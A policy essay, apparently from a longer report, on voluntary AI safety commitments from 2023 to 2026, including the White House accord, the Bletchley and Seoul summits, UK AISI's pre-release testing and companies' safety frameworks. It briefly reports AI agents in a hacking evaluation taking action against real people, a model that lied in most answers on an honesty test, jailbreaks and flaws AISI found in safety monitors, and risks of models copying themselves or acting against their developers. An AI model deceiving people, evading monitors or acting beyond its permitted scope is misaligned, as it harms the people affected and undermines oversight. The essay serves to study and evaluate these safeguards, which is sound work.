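1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
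3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed in 2023.

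The third layer was not new to every company, because Amodei and Sam Altman had each promised earlier that month to admit outside evaluators. Zuckerberg's draft turned their promises into a commitment for six companies, which is more than one would expect of a draft written by a signatory. Extending a promise in this way is the most useful thing an industry text can do, provided that the other four companies carry it out.

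The accord had no penalties and, at first, no dates. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". The signatories accepted in the text that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law, but Trump opposes federal legislation and Johnson described consensus in Congress as "elusive". Without a voluntary accord, there would realistically have been no federal accord in the autumn of 2026, and state laws would have continued either way.

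### The December deadlines

Trump assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it began work in October and told developers to report incidents. On 3 December its leaders met the six signatories and agreed deadlines for the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still calls "nonbinding".

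*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) summarises a White House statement that sets deadlines for each company. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by that date to review compliance. The summary was published on 6 December, before any of the deadlines.

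A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The pledges set no date for finishing the audit, so a company could be in full compliance in the summer of 2027 with an audit barely under way. To meet the roadmap deadline, a company only has to announce its own timetable, however slow. The companies and the government have also not fully defined the "key areas" to monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting. An auditor who starts work before they do will have to ask the company what to audit, or decide alone.

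The auditor deadline may also change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both arranged for outside assessors by November. If those arrangements count as hiring an auditor, both companies had done so before the deadline was set. Any effect is more likely to appear at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. If all four name an auditor in the last weeks of December, the deadline will almost certainly have influenced the timing. It will be harder to tell whether they would have hired one later anyway, because Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of large developers.

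### Precise, targeted and verifiable

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future pledges. Commitments should be precise about the goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They should be targeted at companies for which they make sense. The public should be able to verify them, for instance through a report six months after signing on what each company had done.

The December dates are more precise than anything in the 2023 text. A company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by a given day, whereas two researchers could disagree about whether it had "empowered" its safety team. The accord is also unusually definite about one outcome. The companies are supposed to ensure that their models do not hack into other systems, so a single new break-in would show that a company's controls had failed. However, the 2023 text was more specific about what to test for.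 It listed several dangers for red teams to examine, including a model's ability to copy itself, and the 2026 companies have yet to finish their equivalent list.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, the White House secured essentially the same promises from 16 very different companies, including some that largely did not develop models and so had few weights to protect. The 2026 accord is better targeted because it addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models. However, its signatories include Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, but not Microsoft or Amazon. Both of the missing companies had scored well above average on the 2023 commitments and had shown more evidence of good practice than Nvidia, which signed both pledges and scored 50%.

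*Verification* has improved much more inside the companies than outside them. The main complaint about the 2023 pledges was that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) reported on the day of the signing. The 2026 accord gives the auditing to an outside auditor and makes a board committee responsible for holding the company to account. But the auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the public. The 2023 signatories had at least promised to publish their models' capabilities and limits, and those who signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish a safety framework. If researchers repeat the scoring exercise in 2027, they will be able to see whether each company announced an auditor and a roadmap, but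 they may not be able to find out what any auditor discovered.

### Compulsion in June 2026

Three months before the accord, the same administration made a developer act without asking for a pledge. In early June, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to give national security agencies access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not offer them again until 1 July. In October, Lawfare described the resulting arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

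Anthropic was already selling the models and stopped only because the government forced it to. No voluntary pledge has produced a change in a company's conduct that was as fast, as costly or as easy to attribute.

But the order controlled only whether people could use two models, and did so for less than three weeks. It created no red team, auditor or board committee, and it gave other developers no standing rule for judging whether their own models would be acceptable. A pledge can at least set out in advance what a company should do, including routine work that officials would struggle to direct from outside, such as monitoring a model during training.

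The order may also have made the September accord more attractive. The executives who came to lunch at the White House knew that the administration could take a product off the market, so they had reason to prefer controls they designed themselves. The task force gave them further reason in October, when it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the companies hire auditors by 31 December because they fear another order, the accord will have determined what they did, but the threat of compulsion will have been much of the reason they did it.

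## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023

The British government had far less power over the leading developers than the White House did, because most of them are American. Even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company. But Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, took an early interest in the risks of AI, and in 2023 he persuaded the companies, the United States and China to attend the first international summit on AI safety.

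About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society came to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They spent the first day in roundtables on the risks of frontier AI and on who should deal with them. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met the developers to discuss testing. The law firm Allen & Overy reports that nonprofits and trade unions criticised the guest list in an open letter to Sunak that week.

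On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and wrote that the developers of frontier AI had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Getting the United States and China to sign the same text was a diplomatic success, but the Declaration did not ask any company to do anything specific. The British government addressed companies' practices more directly by asking them before the summit to publish their safety policies, and by seeking an understanding that governments would test models before release.

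### Safety policies on request

The UK government asked companies for policies under nine headings, listed in its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October, and Inflection was a late addition. The government published its own list of 42 good practices the same day and noted in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* that companies did not have to follow them.

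The same seven companies had announced the first White House commitments three months earlier. Six of the nine British headings, such as red teaming and protecting model weights, largely overlapped with those commitments. The other three went beyond them. One was "responsible capability scaling", which meant deciding in advance how to manage the risks of more capable models. The others were preventing and monitoring misuse, and controlling and auditing the data that go into a model.

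Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the first six companies' policies with the 42 practices just before the summit. A group of 15 researchers gave each company two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed to meet, so a perfect score was 84. Anthropic's 82% corresponds to about 69 points.

| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
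|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Collecting and auditing training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Pointed to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting on models and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | Securing weights and monitoring misuse |

Five of the six companies lost many of their points under one of the three new headings. They mostly did well where they had already made promises in Washington, and less well where the British government asked for more. The request therefore exposed some gaps but did not close them.

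The reviewers could judge only what companies wrote, as in the later scoring of the White House pledges. Anthropic seems to have lost points on data because it thought the government was asking only about users' data. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers suspected was too vague to be useful. No company met the practices of inviting outsiders to examine its training data or preparing to withdraw a model quickly if people misused it badly.

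### The first safety frameworks

When the companies answered the government, only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and most other companies published theirs around the Seoul summit of 2024 or later.

Anthropic wrote its policy before the government made its request, so the request can't have prompted it. The summit could still have affected the timing, since Sunak had invited Amodei as early as May. But the government's phrase "responsible capability scaling" closely resembles the title that Anthropic had used a month earlier, and METR had proposed policies of this kind before either of them. The government probably took up an idea that Anthropic had already adopted and asked Anthropic's rivals to adopt it too.

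OpenAI is the rival most likely to have responded. By 27 October it had announced a team to write what it then called a Risk-Informed Development Policy, and it published the result within two months. Because OpenAI already had a name and a team for the policy, it had probably decided to write one before the government asked. The summit may still have led it to announce or finish the work sooner. Google DeepMind told the government that it was preparing its approach but published no framework that year.

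### What the companies agreed about testing

The agreement on testing began six months before the summit. In May 2023, Sunak met Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. All three executives agreed to let a new government task force test their models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June, Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models.

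Officials then had to work out what that phrase meant. They asked for the models' weights, but the companies refused, and the officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. They also worried that companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. The testers could find out whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, for example, by asking about a harmless one that required the same skills.

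The summit brought more companies and governments into the arrangement. Ten countries and the European Union took part in the session on testing, along with the three companies from Downing Street and others such as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. China did not take part in that session. In the agreed text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, which should take place before and after release. No company promised in that text to give any government a model.

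British ministers described the result more strongly. In the chair's summary, the UK government wrote that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before their release. A week later it told Parliament that it had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records. The companies may have said more in the room than they put in writing, but anyone who later accused one of breaking the Bletchley agreement would have had trouble identifying a written commitment it had broken.

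The text also gave each government a role in arranging outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries". For nearly all the leading models, that meant the US government. Britain kept a more general right to protect its citizens from models used in Britain.

### Early access from 2024 to 2026

At the summit, Sunak turned his task force into the AI Safety Institute, or AISI, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It started with £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of its new American counterpart. AISI announced in a February 2024 progress report that it had begun testing models before release.

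Outsiders soon doubted how much access AISI had. That month, according to China Daily, people close to the companies told the *Financial Times* that AISI should work faster and that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of its tests. In April, Greg Clark, who chaired a parliamentary select committee, asked whether AISI had seen the models that developers were about to release, and whether any developer had changed a model at its request. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, replied that pre-release testing was under way but would not give specifics, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). In May, Clark's committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given AISI access, according to wired-gov. Computer Weekly reported that the committee also asked the government to name the models AISI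 had tested.

By January 2025, AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI tested the last two jointly with the American institute, which had signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 (Axios, *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*, 2024). The ministers were therefore right that testing before release had happened, but it was much rarer than they had implied in November 2023.

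Access improved over the next year and a half, apart from a dispute over when Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro. By 2026, AISI had evaluated more than 30 models and had agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. That spring, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, and AISI was the only non-American body it allowed to assess the model's safety. AISI published an evaluation of the model's hacking skills within a week.

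This access nearly ended in September 2026. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI then launched more models on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to show the models to AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies".

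The companies had given Britain access voluntarily, and stopped for a few weeks at their own government's request. The Trump administration reversed that request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change, and credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and executives together. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

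That summer, during one of AISI's tests of hacking skills, AI agents with internet access took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its work around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A developer deciding how much access to give outside testers now has to consider whether they can contain its models.

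### What the tests changed

The clearest evidence that AISI changed a company's practice comes from its work on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025. OpenAI gave AISI versions of the models that did not refuse harmful requests, and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforces its rules, and how it trains the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. CEPA reports that the flaws in GPT-5 would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release.

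This is a change in practice, the last of the four levels of uptake, and AISI's part in it is easy to identify. OpenAI might have found some of the flaws itself, but it had not fixed them by the time AISI started. OpenAI had a reason to publicise the work, since it made the company look cooperative, but a company gains little by exaggerating how many flaws outsiders found in its safeguards.

Models have also become harder to misuse in general. In December 2025, the UK government reported that AISI's testers had needed minutes to find a universal way around one model's safety rules but several hours with a later generation, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from AISI, because the companies also have red teams and pay bounties to outsiders.

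There is much less evidence that AISI has affected whether a company releases a model. Joint British and American tests of a version of Claude in 2024 found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards, and Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet anyway. AISI often doesn't disclose its results or whether the company acted on them, so it may have delayed a launch without outsiders knowing. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

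Companies also do not appear to have tightened the thresholds in their safety frameworks because of AISI. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified levels of danger, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four had taken part in the Bletchley session on testing. They were willing to let AISI help them fix their models, which improves their products, but became less willing to commit to pausing development.

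### The International AI Safety Report

The summit's other lasting product was the *International AI Safety Report*. The countries at Bletchley backed a review of the science of frontier AI, and the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it, advised by a panel of experts from the participating countries. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the second full edition in 2026.

No developer appears to have credited the report with prompting a new test or threshold. It contains no policy recommendations for a company to follow or defy. It also summarises research that is mostly already public, and developers often know more about their own models than any outside writer does. By contrast, AISI can show a company's engineers an attack that works on a particular model, and the engineers can fix the weakness before launch. The report is more useful to governments, which would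 otherwise have to rely more on the companies to explain the risks. If it has influenced developers, it has probably done so slowly, by changing what officials, journalists and new employees expect of them.

### Lasting capacity or publicity

A sceptic could reasonably say that the summit mostly publicised what the companies already planned. This is largely true of the safety policies, and true of early access for the three companies that had agreed to it in May. Some participants suggested more ambitious ideas: that governments should turn voluntary commitments into law, test models early in their training, or require developers to prove some models safe before release. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at later summits, which also fits the sceptic's view.

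The sceptic's case is weaker on AISI. Sunak's task force existed before the summit and might have become permanent without it, but he modelled it on Britain's Covid vaccine unit, which suggests it was meant to be temporary. The summit gave him an occasion to make it permanent in front of other governments, several of which then set up their own institutes. AISI survived his defeat in the 2024 election, and says it now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. If the summit helped make AISI permanent, then even though nobody at Bletchley discussed GPT-5, the summit deserves some credit for the repairs to that model two years later.

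AISI still has no power to make a company do anything. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. AISI proposed new practices to deal with these risks, but said it was not seeking to make any of the practices compulsory.

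## The Seoul summit of 2024 and the safety frameworks that followed

The companies put almost nothing in writing at Bletchley Park that they could later be accused of breaking, but they did so six months later at a second summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. The list was more international than the White House's. It included the big American developers as well as Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

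### What the companies promised

The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describe what a framework should contain. A company sets thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It explains which safeguards it will use to stay within those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. It also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds.

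Suppose that Larch, the invented developer, decides that none of its models should enable a biology graduate to make a known pathogen. Its tests show that a new model could do this. Larch trains the model to refuse questions about making pathogens and adds a filter, but its red team gets past both in an afternoon. Under the Seoul text, Larch has to hold the model back until the safeguards work, even if it has already announced a launch date.

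However, Larch itself chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the filter. If it had set a threshold that only a far more dangerous model could reach, it could have launched on time and kept its promise. The text says companies should set thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but it gives nobody outside the company a veto.

The promise to stop was the main advance on the White House pledges of 2023, which did not specify how red-teaming results would affect a release. The signatories also reaffirmed eight practices, such as protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images, that match the eight White House commitments almost one for one.

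The text also let the companies withhold commercially sensitive details if the harm from publishing them would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. Because the science was still changing, their approaches to meeting the commitments could "evolve", provided they explained the changes in public.

### The rush before Paris

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included all twelve by 14 March 2025. Exact dates for some of the frameworks come from a copy of the list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. The list is in order of publication wherever the dates are known, so the date ranges below for Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and Amazon are estimates based on their place in it.

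| Signatory | First framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 (trial version) |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 |
| Magic | Between May 2024 and 3 February 2025 |
| Naver | Between May 2024 and 3 February 2025 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 |
| G42 | Between 3 and 8 February 2025 |
| Cohere | Between 3 and 8 February 2025 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 |
| Amazon | February 2025, on or after the 8th |
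| xAI | February 2025 (draft); fuller version in August 2025 |
| Nvidia | By 14 March 2025 |
| IBM | None, but a summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung | None for severe risks, but one for AI that runs on devices |
| 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None |

Five companies published their first framework in the sixteen months before February 2025. Seven more did so in the next six weeks, probably four of them in the week before the 10 February deadline. Google DeepMind also issued a second version that month. METR still listed the same twelve companies in late 2025, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) also counted twelve in March 2026.

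No law required a safety framework in February 2025, so the Seoul deadline almost certainly explains the timing. It probably also explains why some of the frameworks exist. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all answered the British government's request for safety policies in October 2023 without producing a framework. All three produced one in February 2025, after signing a commitment with a deadline. They had also had fifteen more months to prepare and could copy from Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither advantage would have made them all publish in the same month.

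The summit deserves much less credit for the three earliest frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs months before it. Google DeepMind's appeared in the same month, but the company had told the British government in 2023 that it was preparing one. Anthropic (2026) says its own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The claim flatters Anthropic, but it is consistent with the order of events.

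The eight companies that missed the deadline suffered little more than bad publicity. They include Paris-based Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax. Stelling and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other leading Chinese developers, never signed.

More recent revisions have coincided with legal deadlines rather than summits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as deadlines in America and Europe approached. It adds that the frameworks still "have weak teeth".

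### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that left out most of what it had promised. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which elements METR found in each of the twelve frameworks in December 2025. Three of those elements are the core of the Seoul promise: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting a release, and conditions for halting development. The last column of the table below shows the overall score that Stelling and colleagues gave each framework.

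| Company | Thresholds | Halts release | Halts development | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
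| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

So only six of the twenty signatories had put all three parts of the core promise into a framework. Cohere's document has none of the three parts. It deals mainly with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and leaves out the risks of models acting or copying themselves without human control, because Cohere considers research on those risks immature.

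Stelling and colleagues set a harder test than METR did, scoring the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management standards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100%. Firm wording such as "we will" earned a higher score than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

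One criterion was whether the company has an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it documents such a role in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it, and the other eight scored 0%. The median score was 0% on this criterion and 18% overall.

None of the twelve companies committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet. None scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words that can't be measured, such as "severe". Plans for keeping control of a model that works against its developers mostly described research still to be done. Seven companies did not mention internal audit.

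Anthropic's score of 34% rates its framework against criteria from industries with decades of practice, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They judged only the frameworks, not what the companies do, so the score does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what it should. The ranking also depends on which documents are assessed. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but a rival assessment, AI Lab Watch, which also looks at safety research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, so there is reason to be careful with that result.

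Their most useful figure is probably 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion from its rivals. Companies could triple the median score without inventing anything, so the difficulty of the science can't fully explain the low scores.

The deadline does not seem to have made the frameworks worse. The three earliest frameworks average 29% and the nine later ones 16%, but the three earliest belong to companies that build some of the most capable models and have since revised their frameworks. Among the later nine, the seven that appeared around the deadline average 17%, while those from Magic and Naver, which were under less time pressure, average just under 11%.

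The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the original sixteen signatories nine days after the deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker gives each company a letter grade based on how its policy compares with five components of the pledge. The grades are the organisation's own opinion of the policy's text and, where there was evidence, of whether the company had followed it. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Six companies got an F, the same number as had published no framework.

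The Midas Project concluded that ten of the sixteen companies had not fulfilled every component, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. It judged the companies against their own promise rather than against nuclear industry standards, which could be called unrealistic. It still found the thresholds vague at every company, including those it thought had technically complied.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

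The first big public dispute over the commitments was about a model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results, and said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the full launch. By then, Google had offered the model to all its free users.

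Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document reporting significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

In an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company on 29 August 2025 of breaking its Seoul promises. The campaign group PauseAI UK (2025) organised the letter. The signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested each model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

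Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It then told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers.

Whether Google broke its promise depends on how one reads it. The signatories agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities", but the text does not say when. On a literal reading, Google kept the promise by publishing a full report 34 days after the release. Critics can argue that a promise to report a product's dangers implies doing so by the time people can use it. Otherwise a company could publish its findings after it had replaced the model and still claim to have complied. Most people surely understood the Seoul promise as the critics do, but the governments could have prevented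 the dispute by adding "before release".

The text is clearer about testing, which must take place before a model is released. Google said it had done this testing, but nobody outside the company could check. The Seoul text did not clearly require Google to give AISI the model before release. Under the text, companies should consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate", and Google's home government is American. British ministers had claimed a stronger commitment after Bletchley, but they did not get it into the Seoul text.

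The strongest charge concerns a promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks, "if at all". PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls the late report a violation of the spirit of the commitments, but calls Google's silence about government testers an explicit violation. Reporters asked Google in April whether AISI was involved. Google did not answer them, and did not provide the information in any technical report up to June. Even this promise has no deadline, so Google could say that it had complied by August. But it gave the explanation only after months of questions, and a signatory that intended to keep the promise could have answered in one sentence in April.

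The letter got some results. Google disclosed who had tested the model and when AISI received it, and the critics could press for those facts because the company had signed a text that mentioned them. There is less evidence that Google changed its habits. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how Google released a much-improved version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode in February 2026 without a new safety report. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when performance increases materially. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and then that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running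 on that model all along.

Like Google, OpenAI published safety reports late or not at all. It took 22 days to publish one on its Deep Research tool in early 2025, and it published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and each company decides which of its models qualify.

### Thresholds that got in the way

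Reaching a safety threshold can prevent a company from going ahead with a launch, which is more serious than the embarrassment of a late report. Most companies that have reached a threshold have found a way to avoid its restrictions.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for writing code. That is a weak argument, because coding models often work for long periods with little supervision, when dishonesty is hardest to notice. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit.

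In OpenAI's case, the dispute was over what its own policy required. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, that should have triggered safeguards against the model itself acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company said that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both examined the wording and found no ambiguity.

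OpenAI may have been sincere about what it meant by its rule. But it wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided whether it had complied, while it had a product ready to sell. The Seoul text does not provide for anyone else to decide what a company's rule means or whether the company has followed it.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if they didn't. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that promise with a weaker one.

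Anthropic says that having to meet the standard in its old policy pushed it to develop better classifiers to prevent people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. It switched on those protections in May 2025. This is some of the best evidence that a framework can affect practice, although Anthropic is describing its own success and wrote the policy before the Seoul summit.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its main argument, in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

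Anthropic had also found thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some safeguards that the old policy envisaged for future models may also be beyond any single company. RAND, an American research organisation, considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

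Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, said another reason for it was that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not easily have seen this pressure. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a commercially disastrous delay, so everyone involved had a reason to interpret unclear evidence in the model's favor. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if the pressure existed at the company with the highest-scoring framework, it probably exists at the others too.

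Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger security, which might stop a foreign state from stealing its models, is now mainly a recommendation to the industry. The company also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as non-binding.

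Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its serious competitors can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither situation is likely soon. Anthropic has not promised to delay in the more probable case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

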